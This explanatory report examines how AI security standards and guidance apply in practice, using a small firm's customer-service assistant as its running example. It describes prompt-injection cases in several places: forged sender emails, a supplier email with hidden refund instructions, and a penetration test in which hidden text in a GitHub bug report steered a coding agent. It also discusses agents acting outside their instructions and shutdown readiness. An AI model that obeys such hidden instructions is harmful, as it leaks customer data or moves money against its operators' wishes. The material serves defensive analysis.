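Limiting an AI system's permissions is one of the more mature controls in the European standard, so it is a fair test of how far a written requirement can guide a design. When an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, ETSI's Provision 5.1.2-6 requires developers and system operators to ensure that its permissions on them are "only provided as required for functionality and are risk assessed". For the 60-person firm, this covers the customer-service assistant's access to the customer database.

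### One provision worked through

The firm starts with a threat model. A likely attacker is a stranger who knows a customer's name and email address and wants that customer's home address or order history. The stranger might try prompt injection by sending an email that instructs the assistant to look up the customer's record. Or they might forge the customer's email address as the sender, direct replies to their own address, and ask for the details. The second attack needs no injection, because the assistant would be handling an ordinary request without knowing it came from the wrong person.

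The standard is of limited help at this stage. Its provision on threat modelling gives three examples of attacks to consider: data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). ETSI mentions prompt injection in the introduction but in none of the 72 provisions. The firm still has to cover prompt injection, since the three attacks are only examples.

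The firm then has at least four design decisions to make.

| Decision | Tighter option | Looser option | Cost of the tighter option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which records the assistant can open | The sender's | Any customer's | It cannot help someone writing for a relative or colleague |
| How the firm identifies the sender | A login or one-time code | The email address | Customers have an extra step |
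| What the assistant can do | Read records | Read and change records | Staff must make every change |
| What enforces the limits | The database, or a program in front of it | An instruction in the model's prompt | The firm must build and maintain the limits |

The provision settles only the last of these decisions. If the assistant's database account can open every record, the assistant has permission to open every record, whatever its prompt says. For the other decisions, either option could comply, because the permissions have to match the assistant's functions and the firm decides what those functions are. If the firm wants the assistant to answer questions from anyone at a client company, access to all of that company's orders becomes "required for functionality".

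To show compliance, the firm could produce a list of the assistant's permissions with a reason for each, the database settings that enforce them, and a dated risk assessment. It could also send test emails asking for other customers' records and check the logs to confirm that the database refused the requests. The standard does not specify how much evidence is enough. ETSI refers readers to a separate specification, TS 104 216, for guidance on assessing conformity.

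An assessor could use this evidence to check that the limits work and match the firm's description of the assistant, but not to judge whether that description is sensible. Suppose several employees of a client company share one account. The firm has to decide whether an employee who joined last week should be able to get three years of invoices by email. That means weighing convenience against the chance of a leak, and the standard does not say how large a chance is acceptable.

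### Why the wording is so general

DSIT deliberately kept the UK code general. In its reply to the 2024 consultation, *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), the department explains that it did not add sub-provisions, partly to avoid making the code prescriptive. It removed fixed time periods from the training requirements. It also moved some material into the implementation guide so that the code would stay relevant as technology changed.

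This argument has some merit. The standard never mentions AI agents, but its provision on permissions applies to them because it covers any AI system that interacts with other systems. Similarly, in *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) call detailed recommendations a "moving target" but expect many broad principles from software security to keep applying.

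Many of the people who must use the guidance want more detail. Only 45% of respondents thought the draft code was detailed enough, although DSIT's reply calls them "a majority". Even among those who thought it was detailed enough and explained why, the most common comment was a request for more detail. In Ireland, public bodies asked the national cyber security centre for practical guidance on secure implementation, according to NCSC-IE's *Secure AI Adoption 2026* (2026).

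Security providers made similar complaints in DSIT's market survey, which took place after the UK implementation guide came out. Some said high-level language was not always specific enough to implement, and some were unsure whether the codes added anything to existing guidance. DSIT does not say how many held these views, and it combined comments from AI security providers with those from software security providers, who were discussing a different code. On a scale of one to ten, AI security providers rated the AI code's expected influence on their tools and services at 6.1 on average, and the most common score was five.

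Implementation guides solve only part of this problem. Sotiropoulos gives examples of practical solutions but says the scenarios are not exhaustive. ETSI lists its own guide as an informative reference, so organisations can conform to the standard without following it. A firm can use the guide to support its choices, but an assessor could not fail the firm for departing from it.

### No agreed measure of "secure enough"

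Detailed testing requirements are hard to write when experts have not agreed on how to test. Some respondents objected that the testing provisions in the draft UK code were too prescriptive, given that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) cut the provisions back to a requirement that system operators conduct testing and a recommendation that they use independent testers. Neither the UK code nor the European standard sets a pass mark.

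The requirement to "withstand adversarial AI attacks" is difficult to apply because it can be read strictly or leniently. Read strictly, it rules out every assistant built on a language model, since nobody can guarantee that such an assistant will resist every attack. Read leniently, it allows the firm's assistant if a successful attack can do little harm, for instance because the assistant can open only the sender's record. The lenient reading fits better with ETSI's acceptance that some risk will remain, but it makes compliance depend on how much harm the firm will tolerate. Two competent assessors could reach different conclusions about the same assistant.

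A numerical limit would not easily solve this. The success rate of prompt injection depends on which attacks the testers use and how many attempts they make, so a standard would have to specify both. Developers could then train their models to pass that particular test. Until such a standard exists, if the firm hired two security providers with different evaluation methods, it might be unable to compare their results.

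### Uses that nobody can list in advance

With a conventional program, a developer can read the code, list the database queries it makes, and grant permission for those alone. But what the firm's assistant looks up depends on the wording of each email. One customer might ask about a late parcel, and another about an invoice addressed to a company that has since merged. The firm cannot list every request in advance, so it cannot work out the exact permissions "required for functionality". It has to estimate them and make corrections later.

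The standard nevertheless puts much of this work at the design stage, before any customer has used the assistant. ETSI allows for some later change by requiring further threat modelling when someone adds or updates a setting. But customers can put the assistant to a new use by asking a new kind of question, without anyone changing a setting.

The model's provider knows even less about how people will use it. The same model might end up in a customer-service assistant, a programming tool or a hospital. When the provider reports a threat it cannot resolve, the firm has to judge how the threat affects its own use of the model, even though the firm cannot inspect the model's inner workings.

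### Overlapping frameworks

A firm can find plenty of guidance elsewhere. ETSI lists 12 other documents under the principle that contains the permissions provision, including a US health department playbook and OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework*. The best-known frameworks have different purposes. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI across an organisation. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes lists of common weaknesses, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary frameworks for managing risk. There are also industry schemes, and Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) covers one with controls in 18 domains.

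CSET has made one of the most thorough attempts to combine this material. Its researchers found 7,741 recommendations in 52 documents from governments, standards bodies, companies, universities and others, and reduced them to 258 in 34 topic areas. This thirtyfold reduction suggests a lot of repetition, though combining the recommendations must also have removed some detail. The result is still more than three times as long as ETSI's list of 72 provisions, partly because it also covers AI safety, privacy and governance.

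Crichton and colleagues describe five problems with existing guidance: there is too much of it, its sources overlap and sometimes conflict, its language is hard to follow, it lacks practical detail, and it takes a one-size-fits-all approach. The combined framework was meant to ease the first three. To address the lack of practical detail, they gathered more than 1,200 papers, reports and other resources, finishing in late 2025, and linked them to implementation steps. For each step, their guide shows when it should happen, which teams are likely to do it, where to find instructions, and whether the step concerns the whole organisation, its data, a model or a complete system.

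Crichton and colleagues acknowledge that the one-size-fits-all problem remains, because their guide is meant for any sector and any use of AI. The firm can use it to find good methods of access control, but not to decide whether coworkers who share an account should see each other's invoices. CSET also based its work on a review of documents, so it does not show whether organisations that use the guide end up with more secure systems.

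Attempts to unify the guidance can also add to it. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) compares existing frameworks on seven dimensions, such as their coverage of supply chains and of systems with several agents. It finds gaps in all of them and proposes a new framework with 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. In this comparison, only Cisco's framework fully covers all seven dimensions, but Cisco chose the dimensions and sells AI security products.

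techUK (2024), a technology trade association, told the UK government that most members who contributed to its consultation response saw no need for a new national code. In the later survey of providers, a few told DSIT that they already based their work on frameworks such as OWASP's, or that international standards would take precedence because they had clients overseas.

### NIST's unfinished guidance

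NIST's main guidance on AI cybersecurity is still a draft. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft came out on 16 December 2025 and was open for comment until 30 January 2026. NIST planned to release an initial public draft during 2026, but the preliminary version appears to be the latest as of early December.

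The profile follows the general framework's list of security outcomes, which should help organisations that already use that framework. An outcome describes a result but not how to achieve it, so the firm would face the same design decisions as it does with ETSI's provision. NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, its detailed catalogue of security controls, to AI systems. The adapted catalogue may be more useful to whoever has to set up the assistant's database account.

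In the autumn of 2026, NIST published two documents on agents that use "super intelligence (SI)" where its earlier guidance used "AI". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) classifies attacks and mitigations, with a focus on agents. NIST is taking comments on this draft until 18 December and intends it to inform later standards and practice guides (NIST, 2026), so practical instructions based on it will come later. ETSI's standard still refers to the 2023 edition.

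The other document, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), lists ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting and handling incidents in which agents act outside their instructions. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy them. It would not suit the firm well. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to act as it did, so a malicious email hijacking the firm's assistant would not count.

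### Endorsing guidance and following it

Clearer guidance is possible, at least for a narrower audience. In *What Should I Do?* (2026), Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues asked 860 Microsoft developers where they did and did not want AI in their work, and turned the answers into 35 guidelines. A year later, 258 developers at Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub, and Pfizer rated them. With "unsure" answers excluded, developers agreed that a guideline was clear in 92% of ratings, that it was relevant to their work in 91%, and that they wanted to adopt it in 89%.

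The guidelines concern the use of AI in software development more than the security of AI systems, but one closely resembles ETSI's provision on permissions. It would limit AI's handling of personal and sensitive compliance data to "least-privilege access", the minimum needed for the task. Of the developers who rated it, 89% found it clear and 79% wanted to adopt it. When they described how they would apply it, the most common theme was specifying which data and tools AI may use and restricting its access to sensitive data, which largely repeats the guideline. One developer did suggest a method, which was to start with narrow access and widen it only if the AI cannot do the job.

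These ratings measure what developers want to do. The researchers did not observe whether anyone followed the guidelines, and Choudhuri and colleagues warn that developers may have endorsed some guidelines they would not keep following in daily work. The response rate at Microsoft was 8.3%, so people with strong views about AI may be overrepresented.

In DSIT's survey of AI security providers, 92% had heard of the UK code, but only 50% named it when asked which guidelines they used in creating or selling their services. Building a system that meets the code is also much harder than knowing about it.

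One developer in the Microsoft and GitHub group wanted human approval of AI's changes to be "enforced by actual governance tools" instead of prompts. Such a tool would block an unapproved change even if a developer forgot the guideline, but someone still has to decide which changes need approval and configure the tool accordingly.

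## Why do known fixes fail to reach AI code and models?

Developers who build on open AI models often report problems publicly on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. Their posts record the fixes that developers suggest to one another.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, collected about 2.2 million posts from the two sites. Only about 1% contained an explicit security term such as "vulnerability", so a keyword search would have missed most of the relevant discussion. The researchers labelled several hundred posts by hand and used them to train a small language model to classify the rest. The model identified 312,423 posts as security-related, and another 445 confirmed by hand brought the total to 312,868, or 14% of the collection.

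They then analysed a sample of 753 security posts, split almost equally between the sites, and identified 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution. The table shows how often these came up. A single post could contain several.

| Area | Problems | Solutions | Solutions per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and systems | 945 | 369 | 39 |
| Outside tools and packages | 339 | 289 | 85 |
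| Models | 164 | 33 | 20 |
| Data | 77 | 6 | 8 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that model and data problems rarely have concrete fixes. The few fixes for models were mostly reworded prompt templates and output filters.

The table somewhat exaggerates the difference because it classifies each solution by what it changes, not by the problem it addresses. For example, when developers discussed how manipulated images could deceive a model, they proposed having ordinary software check the images first. Combining the totals with the paper's chart of which problems and solutions appeared together gives roughly 40 solutions per 100 model problems, and about 46 per 100 for both data and software problems. Developers suggested solutions almost as often for model and data problems as for software problems, but their suggestions usually worked around the model or dataset instead of repairing it.

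The total of 312,868 is less reliable than the analysis of the sample. The researchers tested the classifier on 100 posts, only 18 of which concerned security, so a few errors could have greatly changed its measured accuracy. While drawing the sample, they discarded 13.3% of posts as false alarms. The same rate across the whole dataset would mean about 40,000 irrelevant posts. They also define security broadly. The largest category of software problems, 325 of 945, consists of incompatibilities that make programs crash or become unstable. All the posts come from open-source projects, and someone may have solved a problem elsewhere even if its thread contains no solution.

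One problem that came up 85 times already has a well-known fix: some model files can run code when a user opens them.

### Model files that can run code

To share a trained model, a developer saves it to a file, and the recipient's software rebuilds the model from that file. Many developers have used pickle, a format that comes with the Python programming language. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can call almost any Python function. Someone who opens a stranger's pickle file therefore runs the stranger's instructions on their own computer before using the model. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists eight common ways of saving models, including pickle, with this kind of weakness.

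People have warned about pickle since at least 2011. In September 2022, Hugging Face released Safetensors, a safer format that stores a model's numerical weights but no executable code.

Pickle is still common among older models. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle model in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle models in 9.3% (929 of 10,023) of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Because the earlier figure includes repositories of any age, the two figures don't show that pickle's overall share fell, but the later one suggests that most publishers of new models have moved to other formats. However, OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM all published pickle models in that period, and the most popular had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

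Pickle remains in use partly because safer alternatives don't work with every model. PyTorch, the main framework for developing models, introduced a safe loading mode in November 2022 that allows only functions on an approved list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only as pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function not on the list, so the safe mode would not load that model. Many of these functions came from major software libraries and had legitimate uses. Developers can convert models to another format, but conversion can also cause compatibility problems.

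Default settings can also keep a fix from reaching users. For about two years, PyTorch used the safe mode only if a developer turned it on. Some libraries built on PyTorch now turn it off so that their models keep working. One of these is Flair, a library for analysing text, and one of its models has had more than a million downloads. A user who follows Flair's instructions will open the file without the protection and may never know that there was a choice.

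Users also depend on whoever published the model. In March 2025, more than 500 popular models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel were available only as pickle files. Publishers that add a Safetensors version often leave the pickle file in place for people with older software.

Users who have to open a pickle file can scan it first, but scanners raise many false alarms. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Users may well learn to ignore a warning that appears on a quarter of harmless files. Checking a warning properly also takes expertise. To confirm that one flagged Flair model was harmless, Kellas and colleagues had to review its operations and then read the library's source code. Qin and colleagues' own scanner caught all 92 malicious models in their tests and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of harmless ones,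 but they assembled the test set themselves.

The 60-person firm avoids this problem as long as it uses a language model through a provider's API, because the provider opens the model files. It would face the problem if it downloaded a free model to sort incoming emails by language.

### Signing models and listing their components

A digital signature shows who published a file. Like a cryptographic hash, it also reveals later changes but not flaws present from the start.

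Signing has spread quickly in ordinary software. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports that Sigstore, a signing service that spares developers from managing long-lived cryptographic keys, recorded 46 million signatures within 13 months of its public release in 2021. A common specification for signing AI models came later. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented it in June 2025. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, has worked with NVIDIA and Google's Kaggle to build signing into their model hubs. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

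Signing is less consistent on open hubs. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers there rarely sign a whole release. They may sign the model's weights but not the templates and settings that also affect its behaviour. AI models are also awkward to sign. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that some exceed a terabyte, which makes them slow to process, and that every change to a model requires a new signature.

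Many people run a model as a compressed copy made by a third party, which the original publisher's signature does not cover. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such copies. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression and check that the result matched, partly because the file format has no field for some of the details.

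This gap looks fixable. In a trial with four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details and then reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly on one type of processor. One detail was a setting in the compiler, the program that turns source code into software. In a separate test, changing this setting made the compressed files identical on both types of computer they tried, with almost no loss of quality, but the compression software does not make this change by default.

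Component inventories are also missing information. An AI bill of materials lists a model's datasets, licence and other components in a form that software can read. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used a free OWASP tool to generate these inventories for 97,940 models. The average completeness score was 54.3 out of 100. Only 39% of the inventories named a dataset, 17% described technical limitations and 10% covered safety risks.

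The average score is somewhat inflated, since 20 of the 100 points are for basic fields, such as a serial number, that every inventory contained. Other results probably understate what publishers disclosed. The field for intended use was empty in all 97,940 inventories, which suggests that the tool missed information some publishers had provided. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool may have affected which fields appear.

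Missing dataset names are a serious gap for anyone trying to follow the European standard. Without them, a business can generate an inventory for a downloaded model and still not know whether a reported data poisoning attack affects that model.

### Coding assistants and forgotten requirements

Developers can also leave out a fix that they know. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and then watched 14 of them do a programming task with Google's Gemini assistant. The tasks did not mention security. None of the engineers mentioned it in their first prompt either, although they had just been discussing it. (One passage in the paper gives the number as 12 of 14.)

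Only two of the 14 engineers caught security flaws that the task had not pointed out. One had asked for code to let users update their profiles, and the assistant's code did not check that the person making a change owned the profile, so any user could have edited anyone else's. The engineer saw at once that the code needed an ownership check. The other engineer asked the assistant at the end whether any security concerns remained, and it listed some that the engineer had not thought of. The remaining 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had weaknesses. Years of experience made no clear difference.

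Bappy and colleagues describe this as a shift from preventing flaws to reacting to them. Engineers who once thought about security while writing code now leave it until review, when they may be short of time. Some found their own ways to compensate, such as reusable prompts or tighter limits on what the assistant could do, but their employers gave them no formal guidance.

The study is too small to show how common this is. It also had no comparison group working without an assistant, so it can't show whether the assistant contributed, and engineers forgot about security long before AI. An earlier experiment by Perry and colleagues, which Bappy and colleagues cite, gives better evidence that assistants contribute. Developers with an assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Newer assistants may add more protections unprompted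 than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 2025 model in Bappy and colleagues' study. The engineers in that study may also be more careful in their real jobs. One said the code he accepted in the session would not have satisfied him at work.

### Familiar weaknesses in AI agents

Companies with formal security reviews can miss known fixes too. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests that their team at IBM Research carried out on proprietary products in 2025. One product was an agent that diagnosed bugs in code on GitHub and proposed changes. The other was a platform where customers could build their own chatbot agents. In both tests, the team ran its own code on the systems that hosted the agents.

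The GitHub agent's developers relied heavily on user approval. They assumed that anyone who asked the agent to look at a bug report had consented to whatever it did next. But a report could contain text that the agent could read and a person viewing the page could not see, so users could not know what they were approving. The developers also restricted the agent to a list of permitted commands, but some of those commands could do more than they had realised.

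Neither product isolated its agents well enough to contain the damage. The GitHub agent's environment gave the testers access to stored copies of code from other repositories. The chatbot platform kept data between sessions, so one user might have been able to see another's data.

The developers had reasons for these choices. One team trusted its cloud infrastructure because other applications had already run on it. But its monitoring did not flag the agent's malicious actions, because they came from a trusted internal service, not an outside address. The chatbot platform had few restrictions because its developers expected customers to add safeguards before deploying their agents.

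Eykholt and colleagues recommend isolation, narrow permissions, checks on inputs and outputs, and better logging. Most of these are established security practices, though checks for prompt injection remain unreliable. Two tests are too few to show how common the weaknesses are across the industry. The testers also had the GitHub agent's source code, which sped up their work, though they believe a determined attacker could have succeeded without it.

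Users may not benefit from known protections even when a product includes them. In February 2026, Eykholt and colleagues reviewed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands on its user's computer. It could run tools in isolated environments and had detailed permission lists. But its main session ran without isolation by default, and its permission rules interacted across several levels in complicated ways, so users could weaken them by accident. Eykholt and colleagues want researchers to provide ready-made protections that developers can add with a simple command, without having to become experts in securing agents.

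### Do secure defaults work better than guidance?

A secure default protects people who make no choice. For example, according to PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, PyTorch began warning developers in version 2.4 that safe loading would become the default, and made the change in version 2.6.

PyTorch's safe mode could open every model in 84.6% of the pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues checked. Because the mode is now the default, anyone opening those models with an up-to-date version of PyTorch would normally be protected without having heard of the problem, whereas years of warnings had left many users exposed. The figure is an estimate of what the default could do, not a count of the attacks it has stopped. The low share of pickle among new repositories isn't evidence that the default worked either, because it changes how PyTorch opens files, not how publishers save them.

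Model signing fits the same pattern. NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in its own catalogue by default, while publishers on open hubs must take an extra step to sign and rarely sign a whole release. But NVIDIA also controls its catalogue and benefits commercially when customers trust it, so the default may not be the main reason for the difference.

Guidance can work if it reaches people while they are making a decision. Bappy and colleagues cite an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which security prompts and warnings made developers less likely to use insecure code from an AI assistant. None of these studies directly compares such warnings with a secure default, so the case for defaults rests mostly on how little the older, general warnings achieved.

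Defaults also need maintenance. Two security advisories, OSV's *PyTorch* and GitLab's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files*, describe flaws in PyTorch's safe mode that could let a malicious file run code. Users who relied on the safe mode still had to install updates.

The greater difficulty is that a default that blocks legitimate work gives people a reason to turn it off, as Flair's maintainers did for all their users. Kellas and colleagues tried to reduce this problem with a tool that uses each library's code to decide which functions to allow. In their test, it blocked all 84 malicious models but also refused to load about a fifth of the 252 harmless ones.

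## Why do controls weaken once an AI system is in use?

Suppose the 60-person firm launches its customer-service assistant with every control in place. The assistant can open only the sender's record, independent testers have tried to break it, and the firm has an inventory of its models and data. Four ordinary changes could undo much of that work within a year.

| Change after launch | Control it undoes | Why it is easy to miss |
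|---|---|---|
| An employee pastes customer emails into a free chatbot to summarise them | Access limits and the inventory, since neither covers the chatbot's copy | The work gets done faster |
| The supplier replaces the model | Security tests, which the firm ran on the old model | Most replies look the same |
| The assistant gains permission to change orders and issue refunds | Narrow permissions, and the threat model behind them | Each permission saves staff time |
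| Nobody deletes old emails or the searchable copies of them | Disposal of data | Nothing stops working |

The European standard calls for fresh threat modelling or testing after some of these changes, but that helps only if somebody notices them.

IBM's (2026) study of breached organisations offers indirect evidence that the period after launch matters. It found similar rates of security incidents for open-source models and models from outside vendors, which suggests that the main problem is how organisations manage AI after deployment. The most common causes of breaches of AI models and applications were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations (27%). Organisations often add or change such connections after launch, though IBM's figures don't show when the weaknesses first appeared.

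### Shadow AI

ComplexDiscovery reports that 43% of the organisations in IBM's study had security incidents involving shadow AI, up from 20% a year earlier. By comparison, 21% had an incident involving one of their own AI models or applications. Cybersecurity Dive describes the 43% as a share of incidents instead of organisations, and the two can differ because one organisation can have several incidents. Both report that the figure more than doubled. The rise is too large to explain by chance in samples of this size, though some organisations may have become better at recognising shadow AI.

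About half (49%) of the shadow AI incidents led to lost or compromised data, and 42% disrupted operations. Organisations paid a regulatory fine in about one in five incidents. Yet at most 29% of organisations regularly audited for unapproved AI.

Staff go around approved tools partly because it is convenient. ISACA, a professional association for IT audit, security and governance, points out in *The AI Security Gap* that employees need only a public tool and a reason to use it. Slow approval adds to the temptation. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, in which 87% said AI projects needed faster authorisation. Of this group, 91% also wanted approval and monitoring to be more effective, so they were not simply asking for fewer checks.

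One respondent, a manager at a Canadian healthcare company, admitted to uploading company information to an AI app and said, "I understand the security implications." More training on the risks would probably not have stopped this manager, who already knew them and wanted a practical way to use AI at work.

Other employees have no clear rules to follow. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 90% of respondents believed that employees in their organisation used AI, but only 38% said the organisation had a comprehensive policy on it, while 30% reported a limited policy and 25% none. Compare the Cloud's *One in three European organisations* (2026) reports that 82% of organisations in Europe formally permit AI at work, but fewer than half have a policy governing it. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Nearly Half of Canadian Workers Have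 No Employer Guidance* (2026) reports a similar lack of advice for office workers on using AI safely.

This lack of policies can explain only part of the rise of shadow AI, though Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Adoption Outpaces Safety Policies, Leaving Organizations Exposed to Cyber Risk* attributes the rise to it. The share of organisations with a comprehensive policy in ISACA's poll rose from 28% to 38% between 2025 and 2026, while shadow AI incidents in IBM's study more than doubled. The two studies cover different organisations, but policies alone do not seem to have been enough to prevent shadow AI.

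### Bans, monitoring and approved alternatives

An organisation can ban unapproved tools, monitor for them, or give staff an approved tool that does the same job. None of these surveys compares how well the three options work, so the evidence for each is weak.

A ban is the easiest control to announce, but the Canadian manager said that "blocking access doesn't work". This is only one person's experience, but employees can still open a chatbot on their phones after the firm blocks it on its own network. A ban may also discourage employees from reporting a leak, because they would have to admit to breaking the rule.

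Monitoring at least shows the organisation which tools its staff use. ComplexDiscovery recommends starting by checking network traffic, browser data, login records and expense claims for AI subscriptions. These checks would miss a free chatbot on a personal phone. IBM's published figures do not show whether organisations that audited for unapproved AI had fewer incidents than those that did not.

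Providing an approved AI tool addresses the reason employees looked for another one. The firm could buy a chatbot under a business contract that restricts what the supplier does with the firm's data, and could log how the chatbot is used. But staff may still prefer other tools. In the survey of large companies, 31% of respondents reported that unapproved tools were in use, and 32% believed people used AI in ways their compliance team would not approve.

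For the 60-person firm, the most sensible choice is probably an approved chatbot with an occasional check of login records and expenses. This judgment is based on how the measures work, because nobody has shown that the combination reduces incidents.

### How AI agents collect permissions

At first, the firm's assistant can read only the sender's record. After a few months, the firm lets it change delivery dates, because employees are tired of copying them from one system to another. Later the firm also lets it issue small refunds and read suppliers' emails. Each addition looks reasonable, but together they allow a new attack, in which a supplier's email contains hidden instructions to refund an order. The firm's original threat model misses this attack because it covered strangers trying to see a customer's address. To identify this risk, the firm has to reassess everything the assistant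 can do, not just the latest permission.

The assistant logs in to each system with a non-human identity. When an employee leaves, HR can tell IT to close the employee's accounts. Nothing similar prompts anyone to close a program's account, so its credentials can remain active long after the program has stopped being useful. Several agents may also share one account, and the logs then record that the account issued a refund but not which agent did it or for whom. Removing a permission might break an undocumented task, while leaving it in place causes no immediate trouble.

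IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) found that fewer than half of the organisations studied secured the identities of their AI agents. This may be partly because, according to IBM, these identities often have elevated privileges and are difficult to inventory and monitor. IBM recommends narrow permissions that software enforces continuously while an agent is running, and records that link the agent's actions to a person. A firm could do part of this with ordinary tools, by giving each agent its own account and setting an expiry date on every credential.

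Large companies report that their AI already does a lot without supervision. In each of the five categories of AI that Pogorelec's figures cover, from chatbots to process automation, more than half of the decision-makers said their teams' systems could act within defined rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. Among companies that had deployed AI quickly, 46% reported security, privacy or compliance problems, and 25% reported a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions. The 25% figure combines several problems, so the share that lost track of permissions alone could be much smaller.

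In a poll by ISACA (2026), only 36% of respondents said humans approved most AI actions before they happened. Another 26% said people reviewed selected decisions afterwards, 11% said people stepped in only when alerted, and 20% did not know.

*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews that suggest tighter supervision, held with 16 software engineers and other practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software development. Seven companies used AI in production mainly as an assistant for writing and explaining code. Four gave agents limited tasks, such as reviewing code or analysing logs, and one had several agents working together. Human review remained the trusted check on what the agents produced, and one company in a safety-regulated field required two people to review code.

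Four of the 12 companies had experimented with more advanced agents than they used in production. One had built agents to assess safety risks, but safety work required documented limits on the tool's behaviour, which the company could not provide because the agents' answers varied. Some companies also had to use less capable models on their own computers because their data was too confidential to send to a cloud provider.

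The survey and the interviews do not necessarily conflict. The survey covered many kinds of business process, and a system that sorts invoices by fixed rules could count as acting without routine review. Its respondents were managers, who described what they believed their teams were running. The interviews went into more detail, but the researchers recruited participants through professional networks and mostly reached large companies, which may have more people to check an agent's work.

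Human review also becomes harder to maintain as agents do more. If an employee at the firm takes two minutes to check each sensitive reply, checking 30 replies a day takes an hour, and checking 150 takes five hours. Unless the firm assigns more people, the employee will probably start approving replies after a glance, and the review will provide little protection.

### Practising for an AI incident

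The European standard requires organisations to both write and test their incident plans. ISACA's surveys suggest that few have done so for AI, although the most widely quoted figure needs correcting.

*Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 64% of the more than 1,800 security professionals ISACA surveyed worldwide said their organisations had run no AI incident exercises. The share was 71% among the 494 European respondents, which implies about 61% for the rest of the world. *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the overall figure as 71%, but this is almost certainly the European result, because the article's percentages for security staff helping to write AI policies and implement AI also match the European results.

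Worldwide, 8% of respondents said their organisation ran AI exercises regularly, and 17% said it included AI in broader cyber exercises. Nearly half (48%) either had no playbook of steps to take in an AI incident or did not know whether one existed.

Some of these exercises may have little to do with AI security. Hinton reports that 24% covered sensitive data exposed through AI systems, 23% covered phishing, fraud or social engineering that used AI, and 21% covered misuse of generative AI by insiders. A firm would not learn from an exercise on AI-written phishing emails what to do if someone hijacked its AI assistant.

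Organisations seem more confident in their plans than these results justify. In a survey of 3,200 IT and security decision-makers for the data security company Cohesity, which Hinton also describes, 39% said their response and recovery plans comprehensively covered attacks on AI systems. The two surveys reached different people, but an organisation can also have a plan that covers an attack without having rehearsed it.

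Hengesbaugh (2026), a lawyer, notes in *Thought for the week* that many organisations have tested their plans against ransomware and data theft but have not yet updated them for AI. Hengesbaugh recommends using a framework from the Coalition for Secure AI to identify what might need to change.

### Shutting an AI system down

In ISACA's AI poll of more than 3,400 professionals, 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer. Among European respondents, 59% did not know and 21% said they could do it within half an hour.

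The poll included auditors and privacy specialists, who might never have to shut down a system themselves, so these answers do not mean that 56% of organisations would be unable to stop their AI. But 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented shutdown process, and only 12% said it had one and tested it regularly. Since 32% believed they could halt a system within an hour, at least five in eight of that group did not report having a documented process that was regularly tested.

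To shut down the firm's assistant, an employee has to stop new emails from reaching it, cancel its credentials for the customer database and any other system, and save the logs for an investigation. If the employee forgets to cancel the credentials, an attacker who has stolen them can still open customer records. While the assistant is off, someone must answer the emails by hand. A firm that has moved its customer-service staff to other work may therefore hesitate to shut the assistant down, even when it knows how.

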